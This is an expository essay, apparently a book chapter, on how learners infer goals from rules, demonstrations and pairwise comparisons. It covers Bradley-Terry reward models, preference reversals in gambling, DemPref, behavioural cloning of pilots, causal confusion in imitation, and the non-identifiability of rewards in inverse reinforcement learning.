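Suppose a clinic tells a new receptionist, "Never reveal a patient's name to a caller." The clinic knows the rule and the receptionist knows what a name is, so words should work well. Recordings of an experienced colleague would be a poor substitute. If the colleague let a name slip in one call out of every hundred, 300 recorded calls would still have a 5 per cent chance of containing no slip. Even if the colleague never let a name slip, the recordings wouldn't show whether the clinic forbade giving out names or nobody had asked for one.

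Hart argued that firm rules suit matters where one consideration outweighs almost everything else. The law can have a firm rule against killing because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. A clinic's rule against disclosing patients' names is similar. The receptionist must give the name to an ambulance crew that rings for directions, but the clinic can add that exception in a few words.

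The rule is less clear in borderline cases. Hart's example is a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Similarly, the receptionist might tell a caller that the headteacher has broken a wrist, which gives no name but tells everyone in the village who the patient is. Someone at the clinic has to decide whether the rule covers this, and that decision becomes an example for the next receptionist.

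A magazine's house style is harder to put into words. The editor can tell a new writer to spell out numbers under ten, but may not know what makes a paragraph sound right. The editor and the writer may also understand "warm but not chummy" differently. The writer would probably learn more from reading ten edited articles than from a description of the style.

*A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words* (Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers, 2019) offers some support for this. Teachers learned to sort drawings of fish into two types, then prepared lessons for other people using words, examples or both. When the two types looked very alike, teachers wrote longer explanations but did not use more examples. When more features of the fish varied, they used more examples but not more words. Most students did so well that their accuracy could not show which method taught better, so the evidence is how much material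 teachers thought they needed.

House style involves fine differences and many features that vary at once, which is a reason to teach it with both words and examples. The Santa Fe Institute's *Sharing visual categories through language* describes a later study in which teachers did best when they combined the two. When they could prepare only a little material, words were more reliable than examples. Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations to convey the general idea, then making specific corrections in words. An editor does roughly this when they give a writer some back issues and then mark up the writer's first draft.

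A passenger and a driver who both know the phrase "drive considerately" may still disagree about how much room to leave a cyclist. A film of the passenger's own driving would show the distance fairly exactly. The film might not include a flooded road with people on the pavement, but the driver would still know from the phrase to slow down and avoid splashing them.

The legal equivalent is the duty to take reasonable care. Hart pointed out that lawmakers can't replace this duty with a list of actions such as stopping, looking and listening, because situations vary too much. They also haven't decided how much inconvenience to accept for how much safety in situations they haven't imagined. Hart called this a "relative indeterminacy of aim". Likewise, until it happens, the passenger may have no opinion on whether the driver should stop for a waiting pedestrian with a lorry close behind. Until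 then, neither words nor a demonstration can convey a definite preference, and the driver can only make a reasonable guess and accept correction. Courts similarly decide what counts as reasonable care case by case, so a driver may learn what the standard required only after failing to meet it.

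## What ranking captures and what it loses

A passenger who can't describe considerate driving in advance can still take two journeys and say which was better. But the driver can't tell from that answer what to do on the next journey. To learn from such judgements, a program has to turn them into scores that also apply to journeys nobody has compared.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to do this is the *Bradley-Terry model*. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it by supposing that a person sees each option's true score plus a random error, and picks whichever looks higher at that moment. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the chance of choosing A over B is:

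P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the earlier choice formula with two options and β set to 1. The chance of choosing A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when A scores 1 higher and 88 per cent when A scores 2 higher.

Fitting the model means working backwards from choices to scores. Suppose the potter compares parcels A and B on ten different days and picks A eight times. If the gap between their scores were 0, that exact series of choices would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. With a gap of 3 the probability would be 1 in 656, and with a gap of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 8/2, it would be 1 in 149. No other gap makes that series more probable, so the program uses 1.39.

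If the potter also picks B over C seven times out of ten, the gap between their scores is 0.85. Setting C's score at 0 puts B at 0.85 and A at 2.23. The model then predicts that the potter would pick A over C about 90 per cent of the time, even though nobody has asked the potter to compare them. A reward model for a language model works the same way, except that a neural network calculates each score from the text, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

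The scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to all three leaves every gap unchanged, and Zeng and colleagues point out that many reward functions fit the choices equally well unless we already know the score of some reference option. So we can't tell from the scores whether A is a good parcel or only the best of three that would all arrive broken. People who train language models compare answers to the same request, so each request can have its own zero, and a higher score for a poem than for a recipe need not mean that the poem is better.

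The size of a gap is also ambiguous. The same gap could come from a potter who strongly prefers A but chooses carelessly, or from one who slightly prefers A and chooses carefully. If the ten choices came from ten potters, eight might always want A and the other two always B. If A had won all ten times, a larger gap would always fit the choices better, so the program would need another rule to limit it.

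Some sets of choices don't fit any scores. Suppose the potter picks A over B for its strength, B over C for its price and C over A for its looks, each eight times out of ten. Scores can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance for each choice, although the potter had a clear preference in every pair.

### Judging what one cannot do

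Developers accept these losses because people can judge results that they couldn't produce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues had people watch pairs of short clips of a simulated one-legged robot and pick the clip that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips. It would be very hard to steer such a robot through a backflip by hand, or to write a formula for a good one.

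Comparisons can remain useful when the results are better than any available demonstration. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) paired excerpts by expert writers with excerpts by AI, both imitating a particular author. Three readers trained on Master of Fine Arts programmes and about 20 general readers judged which excerpt in each pair was of higher quality and, with the author's own text alongside, which better captured the author's style. Readers preferred the work of AI that had trained on copyrighted books. Presumably few of the general readers could have written either excerpt, but they could still choose between them.

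However, people who are able to choose don't always choose well. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that experts' judgement differs in kind from other people's. It cites research showing that experts are most reliable when they can divide a problem into parts, check their answers against a standard and get regular feedback. Long-range political forecasting lacks these conditions, and experts tend to be unreliable at it.

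The potter gets to decide how many breakages are acceptable, but can still be wrong about which of two sealed boxes will survive the post. If the potter picks the neater box, the reward function will favour neatness. Comparisons are most trustworthy when the judge can see the quality that matters, as with the backflip, and least trustworthy when an answer contains an error the judge can't spot.

Similar options also take many more comparisons to tell apart. By a standard statistical calculation, about 20 comparisons are usually enough to detect a preference when people choose one option 80 per cent of the time, but it takes about 4,900 when they choose it only 52 per cent of the time. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies comparisons of chat models, calls its own estimates a best case because they treat every judgement as independent.

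### A choice without its reason

A choice between two answers can have several possible reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In two possible answers, the chatbot says it doesn't understand and offers to help. In one, it asks the user to rephrase the problem in English. In the other, which is longer, it names the two words it doesn't recognise and asks for more context. The annotator comparing them preferred the longer one.

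The annotator's written explanation for preferring the longer answer was about tone, not completeness. The shorter answer seemed "a little snarky", and asking for English seemed dismissive. A program that received only the choice might learn that answers should be longer, or that they should quote the user's words, because both rules fit this choice as well as the real reason does.

More comparisons can separate the possible reasons for a preference if the options differ in the right way, such as a short, friendly answer and a long, dismissive one. But whoever designs that comparison has to suspect that tone matters. In answers collected without such a plan, the longer ones may often be friendlier too.

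Asking people for their reasons is more direct. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* asked readers to justify each choice in two or three sentences based on the text. Without an explanation, a surprising choice could reflect the reader's values, an ambiguous task or two excerpts that were almost equally good. Stated reasons can also be wrong, as they were for the shoppers who chose between identical stockings. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that even with reasons, several sets of principles may explain the same choices equally well.

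One study tested whether annotators' reasons for their choices lead to better principles. In the existing method, a language model guessed the principles behind the choices. In the new method, a language model rewrote the annotators' own reasons as principles, grouped similar ones, and kept those that best predicted the choices. These made up half of a list of ten principles, and the other half came from a survey that asked people how AI should behave in general. Of 51 people who compared this list with one from the existing method, 41 preferred the new list for their own use.

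This doesn't show that the reasons made the difference. All 70 written comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new list, but those themes were much less common in the annotators' reasons than in the survey. When another 50 people rated principles one at a time, the new ones scored slightly lower on average on every measure, though most of the differences could be due to chance.

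### Options nobody offered

The survey also revealed concerns that rarely came up in comparisons. Bell and colleagues counted how often people used words related to various themes:

| Theme | In reasons for a choice | In general statements about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

If both answers are safe, safety can't be the reason for choosing one of them. Limits that a system already respects therefore show up little in comparisons, as in a film of an uneventful walk. The differences between the two groups come from keyword counts, and the groups were answering different questions, so the exact sizes don't mean much. But a developer who relied on comparisons alone could easily conclude that hardly anyone cares about fairness.

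A comparison also can't reveal a preference for something that wasn't offered. A potter choosing between two parcels packed with plastic can't show that they would rather use straw. In the basic Bradley-Terry model, one option always wins, even if the potter would be ashamed to post either. Bıyık and colleagues allowed people to answer "about equal", which reduced the number of wrong answers in simulations, and they suggest adding answers such as "I dislike both". That answer would show that something was missing, but not that it was straw. A potter who can demonstrate or give instructions can introduce straw even if no one has offered it.

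Nobody needed to demonstrate the backflip because the robot kept generating new movements by trial and error. People could reward a slightly better hop, then a half-turn, until the robot managed the full flip. This works if each step towards the goal looks better than the last, but people may keep rejecting a step that looks worse at first, even when it is the only way to improve.

### When the question changes the answer

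The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people have a score for each option before anyone asks. If so, someone who chooses one of two bets should also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people often put a higher price on the bet they didn't choose.

Each pair in their experiments contained a safe bet and a long shot worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

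In the first experiment, 173 students imagined playing and chose one bet from each of 12 pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. For the six pairs whose results Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in full, the two questions gave very different pictures of what the students wanted:

| Question | Favoured the safe bet | Favoured the long shot |
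|---|---|---|
| Which would you rather play? | 51% | 49% |
| What is your lowest selling price? | 12% | 88% |

When students had chosen the safe bet, they later put a higher price on the long shot 83 per cent of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. When students had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6 per cent of the time.

Students who reversed themselves had rated their preferences as just as strong as consistent students did, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found that a single underlying preference with random slips could not produce the pattern, so the Bradley-Terry model's random errors can't account for it.

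Many of the reversals persisted when 14 other students played for money and answered every question three times, which gave them two chances to reconsider. Lichtenstein and Slovic describe one student who chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, but the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, exchange it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points, and the cycle could begin again.

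The researchers interviewed 11 of the students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how such a cycle would make them lose points. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

The main explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down too little. The safe bet's $4 prize needs hardly any adjustment, while the long shot's $16 prize needs a lot. A choice has no such starting point, because people can compare chances with chances and losses with losses. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this: prices depended on the size of the prize but not the size of the possible loss, and the reverse was true of choices.

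Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, also concluded that reversals happen mainly because people overprice long shots. The prize and the price are both amounts of money, so people give the prize more weight when naming a price than when choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found reversals beyond students, among casino customers in Las Vegas, for both losing and favourable bets.

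A developer who asks people to pick the better of two answers may therefore get a different reward function than one who asks them to rate each answer separately, even if everyone responds carefully. The bets show how large this effect can be, but the researchers designed them to be almost equal in value, so a small change in emphasis could change the answer. When one option is clearly better, people should usually favor it under both questions. The wording matters too. When students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it, they priced the other bet higher in about half the cases where they had chosen the safe one.

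### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Comparisons tend to be more accurate than demonstrations but less informative, so some roboticists use both. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called DemPref. A person first steers the robot through the task, and the program uses this demonstration to estimate roughly how much each feature matters, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. The person then picks the better movement from each of several pairs, and the program uses these choices to refine its estimate. The comparisons also let people ask for behaviour unlike their own, such as a car that drives more cautiously than they do.

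The theorem by Bıyık and colleagues supports this order because a program that already has the demonstration can choose the question that will add most to it. The program could still choose the question it would have asked without the demonstration, so it can't do worse by waiting.

This argument is sound for a single question. When there are several, the program chooses each one by looking only one step ahead, and the best next question isn't always the start of the best series. The proof doesn't address this problem. It also assumes that people give the same demonstration before and after the questions. A potter who has just compared ten parcels may have worked out what they want, and so may pack the next one differently.

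In simulations of four tasks, with one demonstration and 15 questions, starting with the demonstration gave slightly but consistently better results than giving it later. Leaving it out made a much bigger difference than delaying it, especially when there were few questions. In a simulated driving task, a program with one demonstration and ten answers did as well as one with 30 answers and no demonstration. Zeng and colleagues describe developers of language models as usually following the same order, with supervised fine-tuning first and comparisons afterwards.

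With a simulated robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, which made the program more confident in the wrong goal.

They also found a way to make up for a poor demonstration. The program includes the demonstration among the options in the first question and replaces it whenever the person prefers another option, so at least one option is always reasonably close to what the person wants. They asked people to rank all the options, not just name a favourite. In simulations, a ranking of three options taught the program as much as a favourite out of five. This makes sense because there are six ways to rank three options and five ways to pick a favourite out of five.

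To test DemPref with people, Palan and colleagues had 15 participants train a real robot arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because they had worked about equally well in simulations. Participants used a keyboard to steer the robot's hand as close as possible to a target while keeping it low and avoiding a block. They then watched the robot perform what it had learned from each method in a slightly different layout.

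Participants thought the robot trained with both signals did the task better, and said they would rather use that method again. For each question, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 50. The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the target. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one of the test layouts the block was closer than before.

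This study put demonstrations at a disadvantage. Many participants struggled with the keyboard, and they gave all their demonstrations in one layout. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied training and a better choice of features would have helped the robot that learned only from demonstrations. The study also had no group that used comparisons alone, so it doesn't show how much the single demonstration contributed.

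Participants did not find the combined method any easier. The program took about 45 seconds to produce each question, and one participant found it hard to tell what the questions were meant to find out. The program chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers were, so a question with two identical options was ideal. Bıyık and colleagues later had the program choose questions by how much information their answers were expected to provide. In further studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on the real robot, participants found the new questions easier.

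In the robot arm study, the researchers told participants the goal, and all three parts of it were already on the robot's list of features. The result therefore shows that adding comparisons can help a robot work out how much each known feature matters, but not whether either method would reveal something participants cared about that nobody had listed.

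## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

The people who trained the robot arm knew what it was supposed to do, and the robot had a list of the features that mattered. A learner without that help has to work out what the demonstrator cared about from the demonstrations alone. The argument for showing over telling depends on this, because its third premise is that a learner can recover an expert's unstated distinctions from a record of what the expert did.

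One approach, *behavioural cloning*, copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring the goal. It trains a program to take the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Donald Michie, who coined the phrase, had used rule induction because experts struggled to state their rules. Cloning applied the same method to skills people exercise from moment to moment, such as flying.

### Copying three pilots

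For "Learning to Fly" (1992), Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie had three people fly a simulated aircraft 30 times each. "A Framework for Behavioural Cloning" (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the seven-stage flight plan. The pilots took off and climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned back towards the runway, lined up with it, descended and landed.

Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged 20 measurements, including airspeed, altitude and the angle of the nose. This produced about 90,000 events. People take at least a second to react, so the researchers paired each action with the aircraft's state a little earlier.

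An induction program then built a decision tree for each of the four controls in each of the seven stages. It learned from one pilot at a time, because pilots do the same thing in different ways. One might hold a steady height with the throttle and another by raising and lowering the nose. A tree for take-off pulled the stick back hard if the aircraft was moving and its nose was no more than 4 degrees up, and otherwise left the stick level. Because of the built-in delay, the nose kept rising to about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's usual angle.

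The finished autopilots could fly the whole flight plan and land. They also flew very smoothly, which the researchers called the "clean-up effect". A pilot whose attention wanders makes a jerky correction, but rarely makes the same one in the same situation again. The induction program prunes branches of the decision tree that rest on few examples, so it discards most of these corrections. Bratko reports in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* that clones occasionally outperformed the people they imitated in every task researchers had tried, including crane driving and pole balancing.

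The clean-up effect shows that a learner can separate some of a demonstrator's mistakes from what they meant to do, but only if the mistakes are irregular. If a pilot always came in too fast, a tree trained on those flights would too, just as a helper who only saw the potter use newspaper would keep using newspaper.

The program also relied on information that the recordings didn't contain. The researchers divided the flight into stages and wrote the code that determined when each stage ended. They pruned more and more until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft, then kept the smallest tree that worked, which required knowing what a successful flight was.

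### A successful copy with a different method

Bratko describes a test of whether a demonstration can convey a skill that the demonstrator can't write down. Eight students practised keeping four bars on a screen within limits. They didn't know that the bars stood for the position and speed of a cart and the angle and rotation of a pole balanced on it. Two students who had managed the task then tried to write programs that would do it. They wrote many versions over about a week, but no version worked. They said that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably not aware of.

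Later one of the two, Andrej Zalar, recorded himself doing the task twice and gave ten seconds of each recording to an induction program. It produced several controllers that worked, most of them much shorter than his own programs. His demonstrations had evidently conveyed something he had failed to put into code. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because by then he knew he was balancing a pole and could watch an animation of it. He also took care to make the recordings clean, as a teacher would.

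The controller that Bratko examined reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as Zalar did, and its movements looked more like those a standard engineering formula would produce. This difference hardly matters if the only goal is to keep the pole upright. But if Zalar had been avoiding rapid reversals to spare the motor, the controller would have kept the pole upright while breaking a limit he had never mentioned.

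Bratko got closer to Zalar's own method by giving the program only the direction of the previous push and whether each measurement was positive, negative or zero, instead of exact numbers. The resulting tree was easy to read. It showed, for example, that Zalar kept pushing left while the pole was rotating left. But it didn't show exactly when he switched direction, which is the decision that keeps the pole up.

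### Mistaking effects for causes

A neural network trained to copy a driver learns whatever goes together with the driver's actions in the recordings, which may be an effect of an action instead of its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives badly on the road. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians.

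A test on recorded driving would barely detect this. Suppose an hour of film has ten frames a second, and the driver brakes 20 times for three seconds each. A program that brakes whenever the brake light is already on will be wrong in the first frame of each braking, before the light comes on, and in the first frame afterwards, before it goes off. It makes 40 mistakes in 36,000 frames, so it agrees with the driver 99.9 per cent of the time. If the program drove the car itself, it would never brake, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

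De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simple tasks, such as the video game Pong, by adding the previous action to each program's input. The programs then needed many more demonstrations to do well, or never did well. In Pong, the program with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better in recordings it hadn't been trained on, but it scored fewer points when it played.

They also point to an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. One program saw the car's recent path and the other didn't:

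| Program | Error in predicting the expert | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without recent path | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied too much to prove much by themselves, but all three measures of driving agree. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes programs that repeat the previous action as a widespread form of the problem. Bratko's readable tree may have had a mild form of it too, since it relied heavily on the direction of the previous push and specified only vaguely when to change direction.

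More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the misleading pattern holds in all of them, but breaking the pattern does. If someone switched the brake light on by hand, the driver would ignore it, and the learner would see that the light doesn't cause braking. De Haan and colleagues built a version of this into their method. They trained one network to act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets to find which inputs mattered. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, but the method usually needed only tens of trial runs, because it estimated the usefulness of each input separately.

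The program evaluated each trial run by its score. That score is direct evidence of the goal, so the program was no longer learning from demonstrations alone. In another version, the expert told the program what to do in situations where the subsets disagreed. This worked in two of the tasks but not in the video games. De Haan and colleagues tested both versions only on tasks where they had planted the misleading information themselves.

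Researchers are still working on this problem. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that watches someone pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl, and may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human looked as evidence of what mattered, information that neither the scene nor the action contains.

Comparisons have the same weakness. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which programs learned the wrong reward function even from large numbers of comparisons. The programs needed fewer examples when people were trying to teach them, but every way of collecting the comparisons left some confusion.

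### Recording what the pilot was aiming for

Clones also failed in situations the recordings didn't cover. Bain and Sammut attribute this to the clones having no representation of a goal. A pilot who finds the aircraft too low at an unfamiliar point can think about how to get it higher, while a decision tree can only look up what the pilot did in whichever recorded situation it treats as the same. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that programs that learn from fixed recordings still have this limit, because they can't find out what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently.

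In *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, Camacho and Brazdil obtained simpler, more robust controllers by modelling how people keep correcting their actions as they see the results.

Bain and Sammut's method, GRAIL, learns the pilot's goals separately from the actions that achieve them. One set of rules gives the pilot's target in each situation, and another gives the effect of each control. To raise the nose, the controller compares the nose's current angle with the target and looks up which stick movement will close the gap. For take-off, GRAIL needed 65 lines of code and one recorded flight, where the older method had needed 221 lines and 30 flights. For the approach to landing, it needed 680 lines instead of 8,542, but it had not yet landed the plane. Bain and Sammut expected GRAIL to work better in new situations but had not yet shown that it did.

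The "goals" in these rules were target angles for the nose. One set kept the nose high during the climb, then lowered it at 1,919 feet and again at 1,999 feet. The program had therefore nearly recovered the instruction to level out at 2,000 feet, which it had not been given. The rules did not include the pilot's reason for wanting to be at that height.

A different method, CHURPS, also required the expert to estimate how strongly each control affected each measurement, and someone had to specify the goals of every stage precisely. For example, "Turn left to head back to the runway" became a roll of 25 degrees, give or take 2, with limits on pitch, airspeed and rate of climb. The method was designed to cope even when a control failed, and Bain and Sammut report that its controllers were smoother and more robust than clones. At least part of that improvement came from instructions.

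Urbančič (2001), in *Learning and understanding human skill*, says Šuc and Bratko made an essential improvement to cloning by adding goals and subgoals to the models. A learner that represents goals can respond to new situations in ways a table of actions can't. But it first has to find the right goal, and the recordings may fit more than one.

### Two goals that match every flight

The flight plan provides a real case. The pilots had to turn back when they were 42,000 feet from the runway, and they could tell where that was because the last grid line on the simulated ground was there. Anyone who watched the flights could have inferred either of two goals:

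| Scenery | Goal: turn at 42,000 feet | Goal: turn at the last grid line |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded, grid ends at 42,000 feet | Turns at 42,000 feet | Turns at 42,000 feet |
| New, grid ends at 30,000 feet | Turns at 42,000 feet | Turns at 30,000 feet |

If the two goals start out equally likely, they are still equally likely after 90 flights, because each predicts every recorded turn equally well. Another 9,000 flights over the same ground would not change this. But if pilots carry out their goal correctly nine times out of ten and otherwise turn at the other point, a single turn at 30,000 feet over the shorter grid would make the grid-line goal nine times as likely as the other.

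The same evidence can fit several different goals, a condition called *underdetermination*. A clone trained on the logs could not have detected this ambiguity, because the logs recorded distance but not grid lines. It could only have learned to use distance, even if every pilot was watching the ground.

### Inferring a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal behind actions instead of copying them. Economists had wanted a similar method to predict how people respond to new policies, since a rule that only fits past behaviour may fail when circumstances change. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the machine-learning version in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they faced the problem that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

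The extreme case is a reward function that gives everything the same score. All behaviour is then equally good, so this goal fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell dealt with such cases by preferring the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb excludes the constant reward function but doesn't guarantee finding the true goal. It wouldn't help with the grid lines, because the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the same margin under both goals.

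The formula from the cup-carrying example, in which people choose better options more often but not always, also excludes a constant reward, because someone who cared about nothing would choose at random and most people visibly don't. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains when people choose in roughly this way, even if the learner knows exactly how often they take every action in every situation.

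Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour because a reward function can contain more numbers than the behaviour determines. On a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves from each, a reward function can give every move from every square its own score, which makes 400 numbers. A full record of behaviour gives the probability of each move, but the four probabilities for a square must add up to 1, so the record supplies only three independent numbers per square, or 300 in all. That leaves 100 numbers, one per square, which the learner can set to any values and still match the behaviour.

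Those free numbers represent how good the person's prospects are from each square. A move can be attractive for its own sake or for what it leads to, and behaviour in a single environment doesn't show which. Suppose someone usually leaves a room by the left door, which opens onto a garden. They may want the garden, or they may like that door. If the right door led to the garden instead, they would switch only if they wanted the garden.

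Cao and colleagues proved that a learner can recover a person's reward function, except for a constant added to every reward, by observing the person pursue the same goal in two sufficiently different environments.

Observing the person under two different *discount factors*, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay, also distinguishes a garden lover from a door lover. Suppose the garden is worth 10 and is one step away, while staying in the room is worth 6 at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the garden counts as 9, and the formula gives the garden lover a 95 per cent chance of leaving. A door lover who gets 9 points from the door itself is just as likely to leave. With a factor of 0.5, the garden counts as only 5, so the garden lover's chance of leaving falls to 27 per cent, while the door lover's stays at 95 per cent because the pleasure of the door isn't delayed.

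Other researchers have found similar ways to narrow down the goal. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), let the learner choose the environments in which it watches someone. If it can choose any environment, it needs only a small number to remove the ambiguity caused by seeing too few situations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two or three experts who share a goal but act in different environments.

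These results depend on conditions that are hard to meet outside a simulation. The demonstrators must all have the same goal and pursue it in the way the theory assumes, and the learner must know how they discount the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examined the case where the learner doesn't know the discount factors. In a toy problem with two experts, for every guess at those factors, some reward function explained the experts' behaviour perfectly. About 40 per cent of those reward functions transferred badly to new tasks, so a perfect fit did not show that the learner had found the right goal.

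### Bad at it, or after something else?

The demonstrators described so far are good at getting what they want, apart from random slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes, which makes it unclear which parts of their behaviour reflect their goal.

Urbančič had six volunteers learn to control a simulated crane, shown as bars on a screen. Each made 200 attempts, which took eight to ten hours. All six were told to finish as quickly as possible, yet only some became fast but unreliable, while others were slow and careful and avoided sharp accelerations. An observer who didn't know about the instruction might conclude that the slow ones cared more about safety.

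The volunteers then compared notes and made 50 more attempts each. One of them cut their best time from 76 seconds to 57 with the same general strategy, and credited the improvement to a single number they hadn't known before. This volunteer had been slow at least partly because they didn't know how to go faster. The recordings of the first 200 attempts fit someone who wanted speed but didn't know how to get it about as well as someone who was happy to take 76 seconds.

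Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a general argument. They call whatever converts a person's goal into actions a *planner*. It includes the person's skill, habits and biases. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person's behaviour results from a goal and a planner together, and an observer sees neither.
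2. For any goal whatever, some planner would turn it into exactly the behaviour observed.
3. So behaviour alone can't rule out any goal, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd.

A planner that ignores the goal produces the same behaviour for every goal. A crane operator with such a planner would drive the crane in the same way whether they wanted to lower the load gently, smash it or throw it into the sea.

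Nobody would believe this about a real operator, and the natural reply is that a simpler explanation is available. Scientists usually favour the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour.

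Three absurd explanations are hardly longer than this minimum, because each needs only a description of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. The first is that the operator wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. The second is that the operator wants to make exactly the movements they make, each for its own sake. The third is that the operator wants to avoid exactly those movements and fails every time.

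The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify what the operator wants and how far they fall short of it, including every bias and gap in their knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that irrelevant numbers affect the prices people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include details like that. This part of their argument is a conjecture, supported by the fact that philosophers and economists have not found a simple method for separating goals from mistakes.

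A related result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the correct explanation's goal is reversed, and its planner is also reversed so that it picks whatever is worst for the new goal, the behaviour stays the same. The reversed explanation is only two minus signs longer than the correct one, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its exact opposite.

In one published example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which beats everything he could hold except one unlikely pair of cards. Bob bets confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want to win money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and, judging by his confidence, expect him to have the winning hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move.

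### Assumptions that separate goals from mistakes

People infer one another's goals all day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must be relying on shared assumptions about what others tend to want and how sensibly they act, and that these assumptions can't have come from observed behaviour alone. A machine would need such assumptions too.

Some of the assumptions that narrow down the possible goals can be quite weak. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random rules out the reversed goal and the person who wants nothing. It doesn't rule out the operator who wants each movement for its own sake, because that operator succeeds perfectly. We could exclude this explanation by also assuming that people mostly care about results, which seems safe for crane drivers but would be wrong for dancers.

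Weak assumptions about how people choose leave many goals that fit the same behaviour. The usual stronger assumption is the choice formula with a fixed level of random error. It gives definite answers, but it treats a systematic mistake as a preference. The program would infer that the crane volunteer who lacked one number was content with 76 seconds, and more recordings from before the discussion would only strengthen that inference.

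Another possibility is to explain biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory, and then use biology to work out which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. It would also assume that people want roughly what evolution selected them to pursue, and they clearly don't. Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful about programs that first assume people are roughly rational and then adjust that assumption to fit what people do.

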